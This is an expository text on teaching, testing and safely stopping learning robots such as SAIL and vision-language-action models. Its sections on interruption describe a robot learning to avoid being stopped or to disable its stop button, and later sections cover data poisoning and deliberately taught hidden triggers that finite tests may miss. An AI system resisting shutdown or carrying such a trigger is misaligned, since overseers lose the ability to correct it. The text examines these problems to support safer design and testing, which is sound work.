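Restoring a saved copy of the robot's learned state can undo a lesson only if the copy was made before the fault arose and someone knows which copy to restore. If a care home has 30 nightly copies and its robot now does something dangerous, the maker can test the copy from the middle of the month. If that copy has the fault, the fault arose by then, and if it doesn't, the fault arose later. By halving the remaining range each time, the maker can find the last copy without the fault in about five tests. This works only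 if each test reliably reveals the fault and the fault never disappeared after it first arose.

Rollback also removes every good lesson taught since the copy was made. If a visitor teaches the robot something harmful on Tuesday and the staff discover it on Friday, restoring Monday night's copy erases three days of the staff's own teaching. A maker who has kept recordings could train the restored copy on everything except the visitor's lesson. If the program discards its sensory data, the staff would have to repeat those three days of lessons.

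The restored robot may not behave exactly as it did when the backup was made. If a motor has worn down or someone has moved the furniture since then, the robot will be using its old memory in new conditions. If the backup contains the learned weights but not, for instance, the temperature settings that control exploration, the robot may explore more or less than before.

An outside teacher can't perform a rollback, but she can ask the owner or maker for one. If she gives them her notes on when the robot first misbehaved, they may need fewer tests.

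### Stopping the robot

Neither method is quick enough when the robot is about to cause an accident, so someone has to stop it. A robot that learns from everything that happens to it may also learn from being stopped.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch boxes from outside. Sorting earns a reward of 0.6 and bringing in a box earns 1, because that work is more important. But it rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person then shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, even though the person only meant to protect it from the rain.

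In a worse case, a robot that expects to lose reward when someone stops it may learn to prevent this, for example by disabling the button. A robot could also learn to seek interruptions if they led to something it values. In *Interruptibility* (2017), Yudkowsky treats the problem as part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building an AI system that lets its creators correct what they see as their mistakes.

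Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy instead of an event in its surroundings. In scene s, the robot takes action a with probability

θ·I(s)·π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s)

Here π is the robot's learned policy and π_INT is the one it follows when interrupted, such as standing still. I(s) is the designers' rule for when to interrupt, for example when an operator sends a signal, and θ is an upper limit on the probability that the robot then obeys. The learned policy is called safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

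Whether stopping the robot changes what it learns depends on how it updates its values. Q-learning bases the value of going outside on the best action available there, which is bringing in a box, so the value stays at 1 however often someone stops the robot. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the robot takes next. When that action is a forced shutdown, the value falls, to 0.5 on average. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They also repaired Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from the robot's own policy whenever someone has forced a different one.

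The proof for these methods has demanding conditions. The reward must already be correct. There must be a finite number of states, and the robot must be able to get from each state to every other, which excludes irreversible accidents such as a fall down the stairs. The robot must also try every action in every state infinitely often. Even then, it is guaranteed to learn properly only in the limit, with no date by which it will have done so.

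To allow enough exploration, θ, the probability that the robot obeys the stop signal, must stay below 1 and approach it only gradually. One schedule that satisfies the proof sets θ to 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that state. After 100 visits, the robot ignores the signal at 10% of steps, and after 10,000 visits at 1%. If the operator keeps sending the signal, a robot that makes ten decisions a second will usually obey almost at once, but at the top of a staircase, ignoring it even once may be enough for the robot to fall. An emergency switch that always cuts the power is safer there, but the robot may then never learn what to do in places where people always stop it.

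SAIL's value system uses Q-learning, but Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it. Their proof requires a learning rate that shrinks towards 0 in a particular way, while Huang and Weng kept the rate constant in their simulation. A robot that has to keep learning all its life can't let the rate shrink to 0. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly, such as COACH, are easy to make safe.

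For an outside teacher, stopping the robot by hand may be the same movement as teaching it to stop, unless the programmer provided a separate stop signal before birth. Orseau and Armstrong's interruption is a special signal that the program recognises as an interruption. But if a teacher holds SAIL's wheels still, the program registers effector-imposed learning, and standing still becomes the correct action for that scene. If she blocks its path instead, she is part of its surroundings.

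Sometimes the teacher wants the robot to learn from being stopped, as when she stops it in front of a staircase. But a safely interruptible program is designed to learn nothing from being stopped, and will go on behaving as though nobody will stop it next time. She has to convey the danger separately, for example with the "bad" button. Deleting the recordings of interrupted attempts doesn't solve the problem either. If people stop the robot whenever it is about to hit something, the remaining recordings contain no near-collisions.

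Scheduled stops remain an open problem. If a care home switches its robot off at 2:00 every night to make a backup, the robot should accept this but also avoid starting to carry a tray of glasses at 1:59. It therefore has to plan for the interruption, whereas safe interruptibility makes it plan as if there were none. Orseau and Armstrong think this may need a completely different solution.

### Anyone within reach is a teacher

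Anyone can press SAIL's buttons. A visitor who pushes the robot aside, a child who plays with the "good" button, or a voice on television saying "turn left" can change what it learns. Objects can also do this without a person involved, since Weng and Zhang allow rewards to come directly from them, as with something sweet or bitter.

When teachers disagree, the result depends on the learning rate. Suppose a nurse has praised the robot for weeks for carrying cups slowly, until this action has a value of 1, the highest value praise alone can produce if each lesson ends with that action. A visitor who finds the robot too slow presses "bad" once. At a learning rate of 0.8, the value falls to 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.6, which more than cancels the effect of the nurse's praise. At 0.3, it falls to 0.4, and a second press brings it to about 0. A lower rate protects the nurse's lessons from the visitor,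 but it also slows her own corrections.

Some teachers may be hostile. Zhu and colleagues treat data poisoning, in which an attacker alters a system's training data, as a form of machine teaching. The mathematics that lets a good teacher manage with two examples also applies to an attacker. Their example is a spam filter that keeps adapting to new messages. Someone who knows how it learns can send it emails designed to change what it learns, until it lets certain spam through.

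Not knowing how the robot learns hinders an attacker, just as it hinders an honest teacher. But an attacker who can buy the same model can test it for as long as they like. This helps most if every robot of that model runs the same weights, whereas developmental robots that have learned from different people will respond differently to the same trick. If the maker retrains all its robots together, a harmful lesson given in one care home could also affect robots elsewhere.

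A programmer can restrict who may teach, for instance by making the reward buttons require a key. Orseau and Armstrong similarly restrict interruptions, which their robot accepts only in forms its designers have specified, such as a digitally signed message. That keeps strangers from taking control, but could also keep a passer-by from stopping a robot about to run over someone's foot. A stop button that anyone can press is safer for people nearby, and strangers have less influence over the robot's later behaviour if it doesn't learn from being stopped.

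## Finding out by tests what the robot has learned

An outside teacher can find out what a robot has learned only by putting it in a situation and watching what it does. If it does the right thing, she knows it hasn't learned any rule that would have led to a different action there. Usually several possible rules remain, and some of them will fail in other situations.

### Several rules behind one behaviour

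Suppose that at one of SAIL's corners the walls and the row of ceiling lights both bend left, and a red poster hangs on the wall. A robot could turn left there by following the walls, the lights or the poster. Watching a hundred perfect laps wouldn't reveal which cue it uses, because all three always agree.

Weng and Hwang claim that changes in posters, doors and floors are "automatically disregarded", based on how well SAIL drove past them. But the test images came from the same recorded laps as the training images, so the posters presumably hung in the same places. Weng and Hwang think SAIL copes with changing scenes because it links many separately stored views to the same heading. Those views could include the posters, though, and a robot that had stored every stretch of corridor with its posters would drive just as well in this building without disregarding anything.

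The group later took SAIL to the third floor. Because the posters there were probably different, a first lap without help would have tested how much the robot had carried over from the old floor. Instead, the trainers taught it further with pushes and buttons, so its success shows only that it could learn the new floor.

A robot may respond correctly without having learned to. SAIL had an innate reflex that turned its eyes towards moving objects whenever its learned behaviour produced no action. If a teacher waves a toy and the eyes follow it, she can't conclude that SAIL has learned to find the toy. She has to put the toy down, wait, and see whether the robot still looks for it.

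### Designing a probe

To find out which cue the robot steers by, the teacher needs tests in which the cues would lead to different movements. She can change one thing at an ordinary corner, or use movable partitions, portable lights and the poster to build a mock corner in a large hall. In the table, a robot is assumed to go straight on when its cue is missing.

| Situation | Steers by walls | Steers by lights | Steers by poster |
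|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corner | left | left | left |
| Same corner, poster taken down | left | left | straight on |
| Same corner, ceiling lights off and floor lamps on | left | straight on | left |
| Straight corridor with the poster added | straight on | straight on | left |
| Mock corner: walls bend right, lights run straight on, poster present | right | straight on | left |

The mock corner distinguishes all three rules in a single test. If the robot turns right there, the walls outweighed the other cues, but the robot may still use those cues. Suppose it gives the walls a weight of 0.5, the lights 0.3 and the poster 0.2, and follows the direction with the most weight. It will turn right at the mock corner but follow the lights wherever a crowd hides the walls. The teacher therefore also has to remove cues one at a time, to see whether the robot needs each one, and present each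 cue alone, to see whether it is enough.

Testing every combination of cues quickly becomes a lot of work. If each of three cues can point left, right or straight on, there are 3³ = 27 combinations. With ten cues there are 59,049, which would take 41 days at one minute each. A tester therefore has to choose, and the cues most worth testing are those likely to vary in the place where the robot will work.

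SAIL steers by the most similar view in its memory, so any large change to the camera image, including taking down the poster, could lead it to the wrong view. The teacher should therefore also test it with the poster up and an equally large patch of blank wall covered. If SAIL goes wrong only without the poster, it probably relies on the poster. If it goes wrong in both cases, it may be reacting to an unfamiliar image. She should also run the unchanged corner before and after these tests, in case a flat battery or a dirty camera is causing the errors.

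A failed test can be as ambiguous as a successful one. In the laboratory, SAIL learned to find an object in its field of view, turn its eyes towards it and then reach for it with its arm. Each skill depends on the one before it, so if the arm stays still, any of the three may have failed. A tester can place the object where the eyes already point. If the arm now reaches for it, the failure was in finding the object or turning the eyes.

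A tester can learn more from some errors than from correct answers. A child who says "goed" has probably never heard an adult say it and must be applying a rule, whereas a child who says "went" may have memorised the word. Children often start with the correct form, then overuse the rule, and finally learn the exceptions. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) notes that computer models of language and rule learning have shown the same pattern, and examines whether curious robots can also learn exceptions to rules by exploring. If a robot learns in these stages, a tester who records only the success rate will see the middle stage as a loss, even though the robot may have replaced a memorised answer with a general rule.

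### Methods from infant research

Infants can't tell psychologists what they know either. One method of testing them uses habituation, the gradual loss of interest in something familiar. Psychologists show a baby the same picture until she looks away sooner, then change it. If she looks longer again, she has noticed the change. In violation-of-expectation studies, they show her one possible event and one impossible event, such as a toy that seems to pass through a wall. Longer looking at the impossible event suggests that she expected something else, as long as that event isn't also more colourful or less familiar.

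These methods work only on a robot that looks longer at new things. Weng and Zhang report that SAIL's value system includes habituation, so a tester could show the robot a toy until it turns away, then swap in a different one. Whether the robot turns back depends on Huang and Weng's novelty measure, which compares the expected image with the actual one, number by number.

Suppose the new toy stands in the same place, and 10% of the numbers are off by three times their usual error and the rest by the usual amount. Novelty is then √(0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1) = 1.34. If the tester moves the old toy sideways instead, the image changes in both the toy's old place and its new one. If this affects 20% of the numbers, novelty is √(0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.61. The robot would therefore find the old toy in a new place more interesting than a new toy in the old place. In a baby, the same preference might suggest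 that she keeps track of where things are. In SAIL, it would follow from the number of changed pixels alone, and wouldn't show that the robot distinguishes the toys as objects.

A vision-language-action model usually has no drive to look at new things, because it is trained to carry out instructions. A tester can still violate its expectations, for instance by removing the object the robot is about to pick up, and watch how the robot moves.

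### Current robots that repeat what they practised

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three vision-language-action models in this way: OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. All three do well on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Success rates above 90% are common there. But the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and backgrounds. The objects' starting positions differ so little that a person can hardly see the change, so a robot that has memorised its movements will pass.

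Zhou and colleagues first changed single tasks and watched what the robot did.

| Change | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Alphabet soup in place of the salad dressing | grasped the soup |
| Salad dressing removed | grasped at the air where it usually stood |
| Salad dressing present, instruction replaced by "xxx" | picked up the salad dressing as usual |
| Object moved away from its usual place | reached for the usual place |

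Grasping the soup would be weak evidence on its own, because the robot might have mistaken it for salad dressing or settled for the nearest object. But in the test without the salad dressing, the robot grasped at the air in the usual place instead of at another object, which neither explanation fits. This result and those from the tests with a moved object suggest that the robot reached for a memorised place. For OpenVLA and π0, success fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual position. π0.5 handled shifts of up to about 0.4.

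The robot's response to the nonsense instruction is harder to interpret. The robot had apparently never learned to refuse, so doing the usual task may have been its best guess, which wouldn't show that it ignores real instructions. Asking for a different object in a familiar scene is a better test, because a robot that uses the words will then do something else.

Zhou and colleagues included changes of this kind in their full benchmark, which altered the appearance and positions of objects, the wording of instructions, the task and the background. They ran 50 episodes per task. Changes to positions and tasks did the most damage, cutting many success rates from over 90% to zero. When objects were moved, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks, where the other two models failed every time. The paper's headline figure of 0.0% therefore describes the hardest conditions, not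 every change or model.

The models often seemed more stable when only the wording changed. A robot that understands a reworded instruction will pass this test, but so will one that ignores the words. Zhou and colleagues favour the second explanation and call the stability illusory. But elsewhere they report that small changes in wording cause severe problems, which is hard to reconcile with a robot that ignores words. They also found that a model could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on when told to do either, but failed when told to do both in a row. If the two single tasks start from the same scene, the model must have used the words to choose between them. So the evidence that these models memorise positions is stronger than the evidence that they ignore language.

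Such shortcuts can come from the way people assemble training data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes them to too little variety within each collection of recordings and large differences between collections. For example, one laboratory might record 500 examples of lifting a cup in front of a white wall, and a second laboratory might record 500 examples of folding a towel in front of a blue one. If a cup and a towel are on the table every time, the colour of the wall predicts the right task in all 1,000 recordings, so a network can ignore the instruction without making an error. If each laboratory records the other task in 50 of its 500 examples, the colour predicts the right task in only 900 recordings, and the network has to use the instruction to get the other 100 right. The box-folding robot that learned to rely on whether its cage was there had a similar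 problem.

More tests for shortcuts have followed. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) cites LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-X, which test robustness more broadly, and LIBERO-Para, which focuses on reworded instructions. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each robot's score after a change with its score before, which matters when robots start from different levels. If one robot falls from 95% to 60% and another from 65% to 60%, they now perform equally well, but the first relied much more on what the tester changed. The comparison is less useful for a robot that starts at 10%, because its score can't fall much.

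All the robots in *LIBERO-PRO* worked in simulation, where a tester can remove a bottle with one line of code and repeat the scene exactly. Care home staff can do much the same by hand. They can move the cup to the other end of the table, take it away, or ask for the plate instead, and find out in a few minutes whether their robot has the same weakness.

### Why no set of tests is complete

A tester may miss a rule that the robot has learned, however many tests they run. In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore analysed experiments on a machine that the experimenter can't open. The machine has a finite number of internal states, and each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, another machine would have given the same outputs but would behave differently in some other experiment.

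Suppose a robot has turned correctly at 1,000 corners. It might still contain a counter that makes it turn the wrong way at the 1,001st, but it would need about 1,000 states to keep count. A tester who knows that the robot has at most 500 states can rule this out. With a known limit on the number of states, a finite experiment can identify how the robot behaves, as long as the robot can get from every state to every other.

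Engineers use this idea in conformance testing, which checks whether a machine does what its specification requires. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 described methods for machines that may have more states than the specification. The tester brings the machine into each state in the specification, tries every sequence of inputs up to a certain length, and checks which state the machine has reached. For n specified states, p possible inputs and up to k extra states, the number of test sequences is at most about

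n² · p^(k+1)

Each extra state multiplies the work by the number of inputs.

Suppose a robot can encounter ten different situations and should respond to each one the same way every time, which takes only one state. But its memory also contains a rule that makes it do something dangerous after one particular sequence of six situations. To follow this rule, it has to remember how much of the sequence it has just seen, from none to five steps, which takes six states. With n = 1, p = 10 and k = 5, the formula gives 10⁶, or a million, sequences. Testing them all at ten seconds each takes about 116 days.

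If the dangerous sequence works wherever it occurs, the tests can overlap. A route of about a million steps can include every six-step sequence exactly once, and at the same speed it would take 19 days. If the dangerous sequence had seven steps, the same method would take more than six months.

A shortcut that a robot learns by accident is unlikely to depend on six situations in an exact order, so most faults are easier to find than this one. The calculation matters more when someone may have deliberately taught the robot a trigger.

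A tester who can't see what the robot has learned may still know how its program works, and that knowledge can rule out many rival hypotheses without a test. SAIL's steering program, for example, uses only the last three steps, about 0.3 seconds, and the wheels' current heading. Its steering therefore can't depend on which six doors the robot has passed, unless the heading carries that information forward or the robot learns something on the way.

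### When each test is also a lesson

A tester has no useful limit on the number of states a developmental robot can have. Weng and Hwang compare the brain to a finite state machine in which experience changes both the states and their number. The only firm limit is the size of the memory. What SAIL had learned took up less than 300 megabytes, or 2.4 billion bits. That many bits can represent 2^2,400,000,000 states, a number with more than 700 million digits, so this limit is too large to be useful in Chow's formula.

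His method also requires the tester to return the machine to its starting state after each sequence. She can drive a robot back to the start of the corridor, but she can't undo the experience it gained there.

How much a test teaches the robot depends on its program. SAIL's steering program updates its memory only when it receives a correct heading, and otherwise looks up the best match. A run without pushes should therefore leave the robot's knowledge of the corridor largely unchanged. But if the robot is about to hit a wall, the tester has to push it away, and the program learns from that push. The tests that reveal a fault are therefore the most likely to change what the robot has learned. Under Michigan State University's later requirements for developmental robots, the robot must learn even during hands-off runs, because it has to use every new observation to update its representation.

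Unrewarded tests can also weaken behaviour that the robot learned through reward. At a learning rate of 0.3, five unrewarded repetitions leave an action with only 17% of the value that praise gave it. Suppose a tester checks whether the robot still prefers the praised action to an alternative worth 20% as much by letting it choose repeatedly without reward. The robot will probably choose the praised action five times and then switch to the alternative. The tester may conclude that it had learned the action badly, when in fact her tests caused the switch. Pressing "good" after each correct choice would prevent this, but it would also strengthen the preference she is trying to measure.

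The owner or maker can solve most of this by saving a copy of the robot's learned state and restoring it before each probe, so that every probe starts from the same state. The maker can also load the copy into several robots and divide the probes among them. With 100 robots that have identical bodies, the 116-day search would take a little over a day.

An outside teacher without such help should start with the probe that matters most, because only the first one tests the robot exactly as her lessons left it. If she has several robots with the same training, she can give each a different probe and leave one alone for comparison. Robots that learned in different homes won't work for this, because their experiences differ.

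### Weng's test protocol

In June 2023, Weng presented *A Protocol for Testing Conscious Learning Robots* at a conference on neural networks. *An Algorithmic Theory for Conscious Learning* uses "conscious learning" for a process that starts in the three-dimensional world, passes through flat camera images and motor signals, and ends back in the world. Nobody marks objects in the robot's images or has to move its effectors. SAIL's first corridor lessons would not have qualified, because the teacher pushed the robot. The definition concerns how a robot learns, so meeting it would not show whether the robot feels anything.

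No test of a robot's finished behaviour can prove how the robot learned it. Two robots may drive identically along a corridor, though one learned from a teacher's pushes and the other from its own attempts. To tell which is which, a tester would have to watch them from the start of their learning or trust the developers' records. An outside teacher who buys a trained robot can only trust the records.

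Weng has also argued for years that common tests of learning systems mislead people. Michigan State University's page lists eight of his papers on what he calls post-selection misconduct, in which developers train many networks and report only the one with the best score. Suppose a developer trains 20 robots that each succeed 80% of the time, and tests each one in 50 trials. The best of them will typically score about 90% by luck. In a new test, it should score about 80%.

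Weng concludes that the luckiest network will do no better than the average network in a future test. This is true of the 20 equal robots but not in general. If ten of the robots succeed 70% of the time and ten succeed 90% of the time, the one with the best score almost certainly comes from the better group, so it makes sense to choose it. But the developer would be wrong to report the score used to make that choice. A second test, on tasks that played no part in the choice, gives a fair estimate in both cases.

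Testers following Weng's principles might choose a robot beforehand, follow it from birth, keep its skull closed and then test it in a building its developers have never seen. A high score would be good evidence that the robot can learn and apply a skill under those conditions. But if the new building has the same kind of lighting as the old one, the score would not show whether the robot steers by the walls or by the lights. To find out, the testers would have to add tests in which the walls and the lights indicate different directions. Without opening the skull, they can test only for the rules they have thought of.

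## Asking the robot what it has learned

A robot's signals can point a tester to a rule she hasn't thought of. The robot may look towards the bin where it expects a cup to go, slow down when it is unsure, ask a question, or explain its choice. But these signals come from the same program as the behaviour she is trying to understand, so they can be wrong too, and she may misread a correct one.

### Showing the expected move

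While a teacher demonstrates a task, the robot usually does nothing, so she can't tell what it has understood. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had the robot show what it expected the teacher to do next. The task was to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape.

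The learner gives each rule it considers a probability and updates it after every demonstration. Suppose it considers only "nearest bin", with a probability of 0.6, and "same shape", with 0.4. It assumes that a teacher follows her rule 90% of the time and picks each of the other two bins 5% of the time. She now picks up an object that is nearest to bin 1 but has the shape of bin 3. The learner expects bin 1 with a probability of

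0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56

It therefore turns towards bin 1 at 56% of its top speed, which shows how confident it is. If she chooses bin 3, the probability of "same shape" rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.03) = 0.92.

In an online study, 87 people each taught one of three kinds of virtual learner, first without this signal and then with it. Afterwards they rated how well the learner understood each rule, and the researchers compared these ratings with its performance.

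| Learner | Teacher's estimate with the signal | Learner's final performance |
|---|---|---|
| No initial preference among rules | more accurate for both rings | no significant change |
| Strong initial preference for the nearest bin | no significant change | better |
| Unable to take shape into account | more accurate for the outer ring | worse |

How much the signal helped people's estimates depended on the learner. This interaction accounted for about 32% of the otherwise unexplained variation in people's errors about the outer ring, and about 10% of that in their errors about the inner ring (partial eta squared, calculated from the published F values of 19.78 and 4.51).

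The learner that couldn't use shape could never master the outer ring. With the signal, people gave it more examples before they realised this, and its performance fell, perhaps because those examples disrupted what it had learned about the inner ring. But people ended up with a more accurate idea of what it could do, which matters if they have to decide whether to rely on it.

Huang and colleagues had everyone teach without the signal first, because people who had already seen it would have known how the learner worked. Practice may therefore explain part of the improvement, but practice alone would not easily explain why the effects differed so much between learners.

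The signal was less clear on a physical robot. Seventeen students taught a PR2, a large two-armed robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. The researchers didn't explain the movement, and only nine students connected it with what the robot believed. The others thought it was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding. When the nine taught the robot, it learned better with the signal (F = 9.53, a partial eta squared of 0.54), and their estimates improved only for the inner ring. The other eight showed none of these benefits. This comparison is weak evidence that understanding the gaze caused the benefits, because the students who understood it may also have been more attentive teachers.

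Almost nobody noticed that the head turned at different speeds. In the online study, too, varying the speed made no significant difference to how well people taught. Programming a robot to hesitate when it is uncertain helps its teacher only if the teacher notices the hesitation.

### Comparing the lesson with the intention

A teacher may also misjudge a lesson because the robot learned something other than what she meant to teach. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) summarises research that traces many misunderstandings to a mismatch between teachers' intentions and how the robot learns.

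In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) tested whether feedback about this mismatch helps. They asked 150 people online to teach a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle similar to sudoku. In each of up to 25 rounds, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and wrote down what she wanted it to learn. The robot saw only the tokens, so three small ones taught it "small" even if she had meant to teach "large".

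One group received feedback that compared the written intention with what the robot had learned. A second group found out only whether the robot had learned anything, and a third received no such feedback. With 50 people in each group, the average scores were 10.52, 9.54 and 8.88 out of 13. The first group scored 0.56 standard deviations higher than the third and 0.33 higher than the second (Cohen's d). The smaller difference only just reached significance in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.10.

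The formula for the mismatch is

mismatch = 1 − (intended concepts learned)/(all concepts learned)

In one of Richter and colleagues' examples, a teacher wants to teach "different shapes" and "different colours" but shows three colours and only two shapes. The robot learns only "different colours", so the published formula gives a mismatch of 1 − 1/1 = 0, a perfect match. They list the mismatch as 0.5, which you would get by dividing by the two intended concepts. The published formula therefore can't be quite the one they used for their examples.

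People in the first group taught better but didn't feel they understood the robot. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the statement that they had a correct mental model of how it learned 2.06 on average, slightly lower than the other groups did. The feedback also came from a separate "supervisor" program that had an exact list of the concepts the robot had learned. A developmental robot has no such list to compare with the teacher's words.

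All three groups watched the robot fill in the puzzle grid after every fifth round, using what it had learned so far. Such a preview shows the teacher much more than a turn of the head does. But the group that had only these previews taught the robot just 68% of the concepts on average. Because all three groups saw the previews, the experiment can't measure how much they helped.

Previews, replays and questions also interrupt the lesson. Huang and colleagues cite research in which people felt frustrated and disengaged when a robot's questions took control of the teaching away from them. A teacher can learn from a question where the robot is unsure, but she can't conclude from its silence that it knows the rest, because a robot that can't take shape into account, for example, will never ask whether shape matters.

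### Calibrated confidence

Some robots can report, as a percentage, how confident they are that an action will succeed. These estimates are calibrated if they match how often the actions do succeed, so of 100 actions reported at 90% confidence, about 90 should succeed. If only 70 do, the robot is overconfident. An external teacher can check this by recording each estimate and its outcome, then comparing each confidence level with the actual success rate at that level.

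Calibration alone doesn't make the announcements useful. Two robots could each succeed in 70 of 100 attempts. The first announces 70% every time. The second announces 90% before 50 attempts, of which 45 succeed, and 50% before the other 50, of which 25 succeed. Both are calibrated, but only the second tells the teacher when to watch closely.

The robot's confidence also depends on which rules its program includes, because the calculation compares only those rules. A sorting robot may report 95% confidence that objects go in the nearest bin because its program has no rule for sorting by shape.

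### When a robot should ask for help

Conformal prediction lets a robot use its confidence to decide when to ask for help, even if that confidence is badly calibrated. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and others used it with a language model that generates several possible next steps. The robot acts if only one step remains plausible and otherwise asks a person.

Suppose someone asks a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the table. The maker first collects 99 similar requests for which people have supplied the right answer. For each one, the program calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the robot assigned to the right answer, so a high score means the robot assigned that answer a low probability.

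If the robot should overlook the right answer at most 10% of the time, the maker sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option for a new request that has a probability of at least 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and a plate 0.10, it keeps both bowls and has to ask. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.85, it keeps only that one and goes ahead.

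The method works because the new request's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, provided nothing distinguishes that request from the other 99. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in those cases the robot keeps the right answer.

Even if the right answer is among the robot's options for 90% of requests, the robot can be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts alone. Out of 100 requests, it might ask about 60, always with the right answer among its options, and act alone on the other 40. The ten failures would then all be among those 40, so it would get a quarter of them wrong. The maker should therefore report the error rate for unaided actions separately.

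The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the old and new requests could have come in any order without changing the probabilities. This fails if the care home buys new bowls that the robot confuses, or if the robot moves to a kitchen with different light. It can also fail when the robot learns. After a few misleading lessons, the robot might give the metal bowl a probability of 0.95 and put it in the microwave without asking. The limit of 0.25 was based on the robot's scores before those lessons, and it now scores its options differently.

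The maker can collect new examples and calculate a new limit, but a robot that learns all day immediately starts to differ from the tested version. Keeping its learned state fixed between calibrations would solve this, but the robot would lose some of its ability to learn on the spot.

### What a robot can sense of itself

A robot needs some access to its own state to report on it. Weng and Zhang point out that in the usual model of an agent, which covers anything from a thermostat to a space shuttle, the agent senses and acts on only the outside world, so it cannot perceive or explain its own decisions. They propose a self-aware, self-effecting (SASE) agent, which also has internal sensors and internal effectors. Its sensory list x(t) includes part of its internal representation, and its action list a(t) includes actions on that representation, such as shifting attention from one part of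 an image to another.

Weng and Zhang concede that even a brain doesn't sense all of its own representations. People who see a visual illusion, for example, can't sense why they see it. A SASE robot might likewise be able to report that it is attending to the left half of an image, but not why it is attending to that half.

Even a state that the robot senses can be hard for it to report, because it has to learn the words. A teacher who is teaching it "cup" can see the cup and correct a wrong answer, but when she teaches it to say "I was looking at the poster", she can't see which part of the image it was using. She might reward the sentence whenever the camera points at the poster, even if the robot is using the wall next to it. The robot would then have learned to describe what she can already see from outside, and she would learn nothing new from its report.

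Here, "self-aware" means only that some of the robot's internal signals feed back into its perception. A robot can meet this definition and still give inaccurate reports.

### Checks by the robot and checks on the robot

A robot can also check its knowledge by acting on it. *Some Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics* (Stoytchev, 2009) builds on the verification principle that the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2001. Under this principle, an AI system can acquire and keep only knowledge it can check for itself.

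Stoytchev argues that programmers put hidden assumptions into a robot, which it cannot test and therefore cannot correct. For example, many robots treat a short reading from a distance sensor as an obstacle, so outdoors a robot with a laser range finder can't distinguish grass from steel rods. He suggests that the robot drive slowly into the object to find out whether it gives way.

Stoytchev borrows the terms "strong" and "weak" verification from the philosopher Alfred Ayer but defines them differently. For Ayer, a statement is verifiable in the strong sense if experience could establish it conclusively, and in the weak sense if experience could make it probable. Stoytchev uses "strong" for a check that the robot physically carries out and "weak" for one that it has the sensors, effectors and abilities to carry out. A robot that has driven through one clump of grass has done a strong check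 in Stoytchev's sense, but it has only made it probable that the next clump will give way, which is weak verification in Ayer's sense. Stoytchev's weak sense is important for safety because it lets a robot keep the knowledge that it would fall down the stairs without having to test it by falling.

He concludes from this principle that a robot needs a body, since it can't verify anything without acting. He also concludes that what a robot learns is subjective, because it depends on the robot's sensors, abilities and history. Two robots with the same program can therefore represent the same object differently, so a teacher can't assume that one robot's report also describes the other.

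Stoytchev's *Five Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics*, an earlier version of the paper, goes further and says that a robot should tell its programmers what is wrong with it. He cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that the operators of a sufficiently complex system must accept its explanation of a fault. This view is too pessimistic when people can test the robot's behaviour. If a robot attributes its wrong turns to a weak battery, they can charge the battery and send the robot down the corridor again.

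The robot's own checks also don't show whether it behaves as its owner requires. Suppose a care robot has learned that a gentle push opens a bedroom door. It can confirm this every day by opening the door. But the staff want to know whether it stays out of bedrooms unless someone asks it in, and each successful push would break that rule. The robot might notice that residents object, but the staff set the rule and judge whether the robot has followed it.

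A robot's check can also fail if it relies on the same faulty data as the original judgement. If its camera is over-exposed, the robot may misjudge the corridor's direction and then use the same image to confirm that it has turned correctly. A person standing next to the robot or a separate sensor can catch such an error.

### Do the stated reasons determine the action?

Some recent vision-language-action models write out their reasoning before the robot moves. If the action depends on this text, a person can read it to predict what the robot will do. But the model may also choose the action without relying on the text.

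One way to test whether a model's reasoning affects its actions is to interrupt it. *Fast ECoT* (2025) forces a model to act after only the first few steps of its reasoning and compares the result with the action it chooses after all of them. If the robot would move 5 cm to the left after two steps but 5 cm to the right after all six, the later steps changed the action. If the movement is the same wherever the reasoning stops, the later steps probably had no effect.

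Changing the text is a more direct test. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with one model on ten simulated tasks in which only the words determined the goal. The robot normally succeeded 97.3% of the time. When the instruction named the wrong objects, success fell to 11.5%. Combining this wrong instruction with the reasoning for the right one raised success to 59.3%, and success rose on every task. Wrong reasoning with a correct instruction lowered success to 76.5%.

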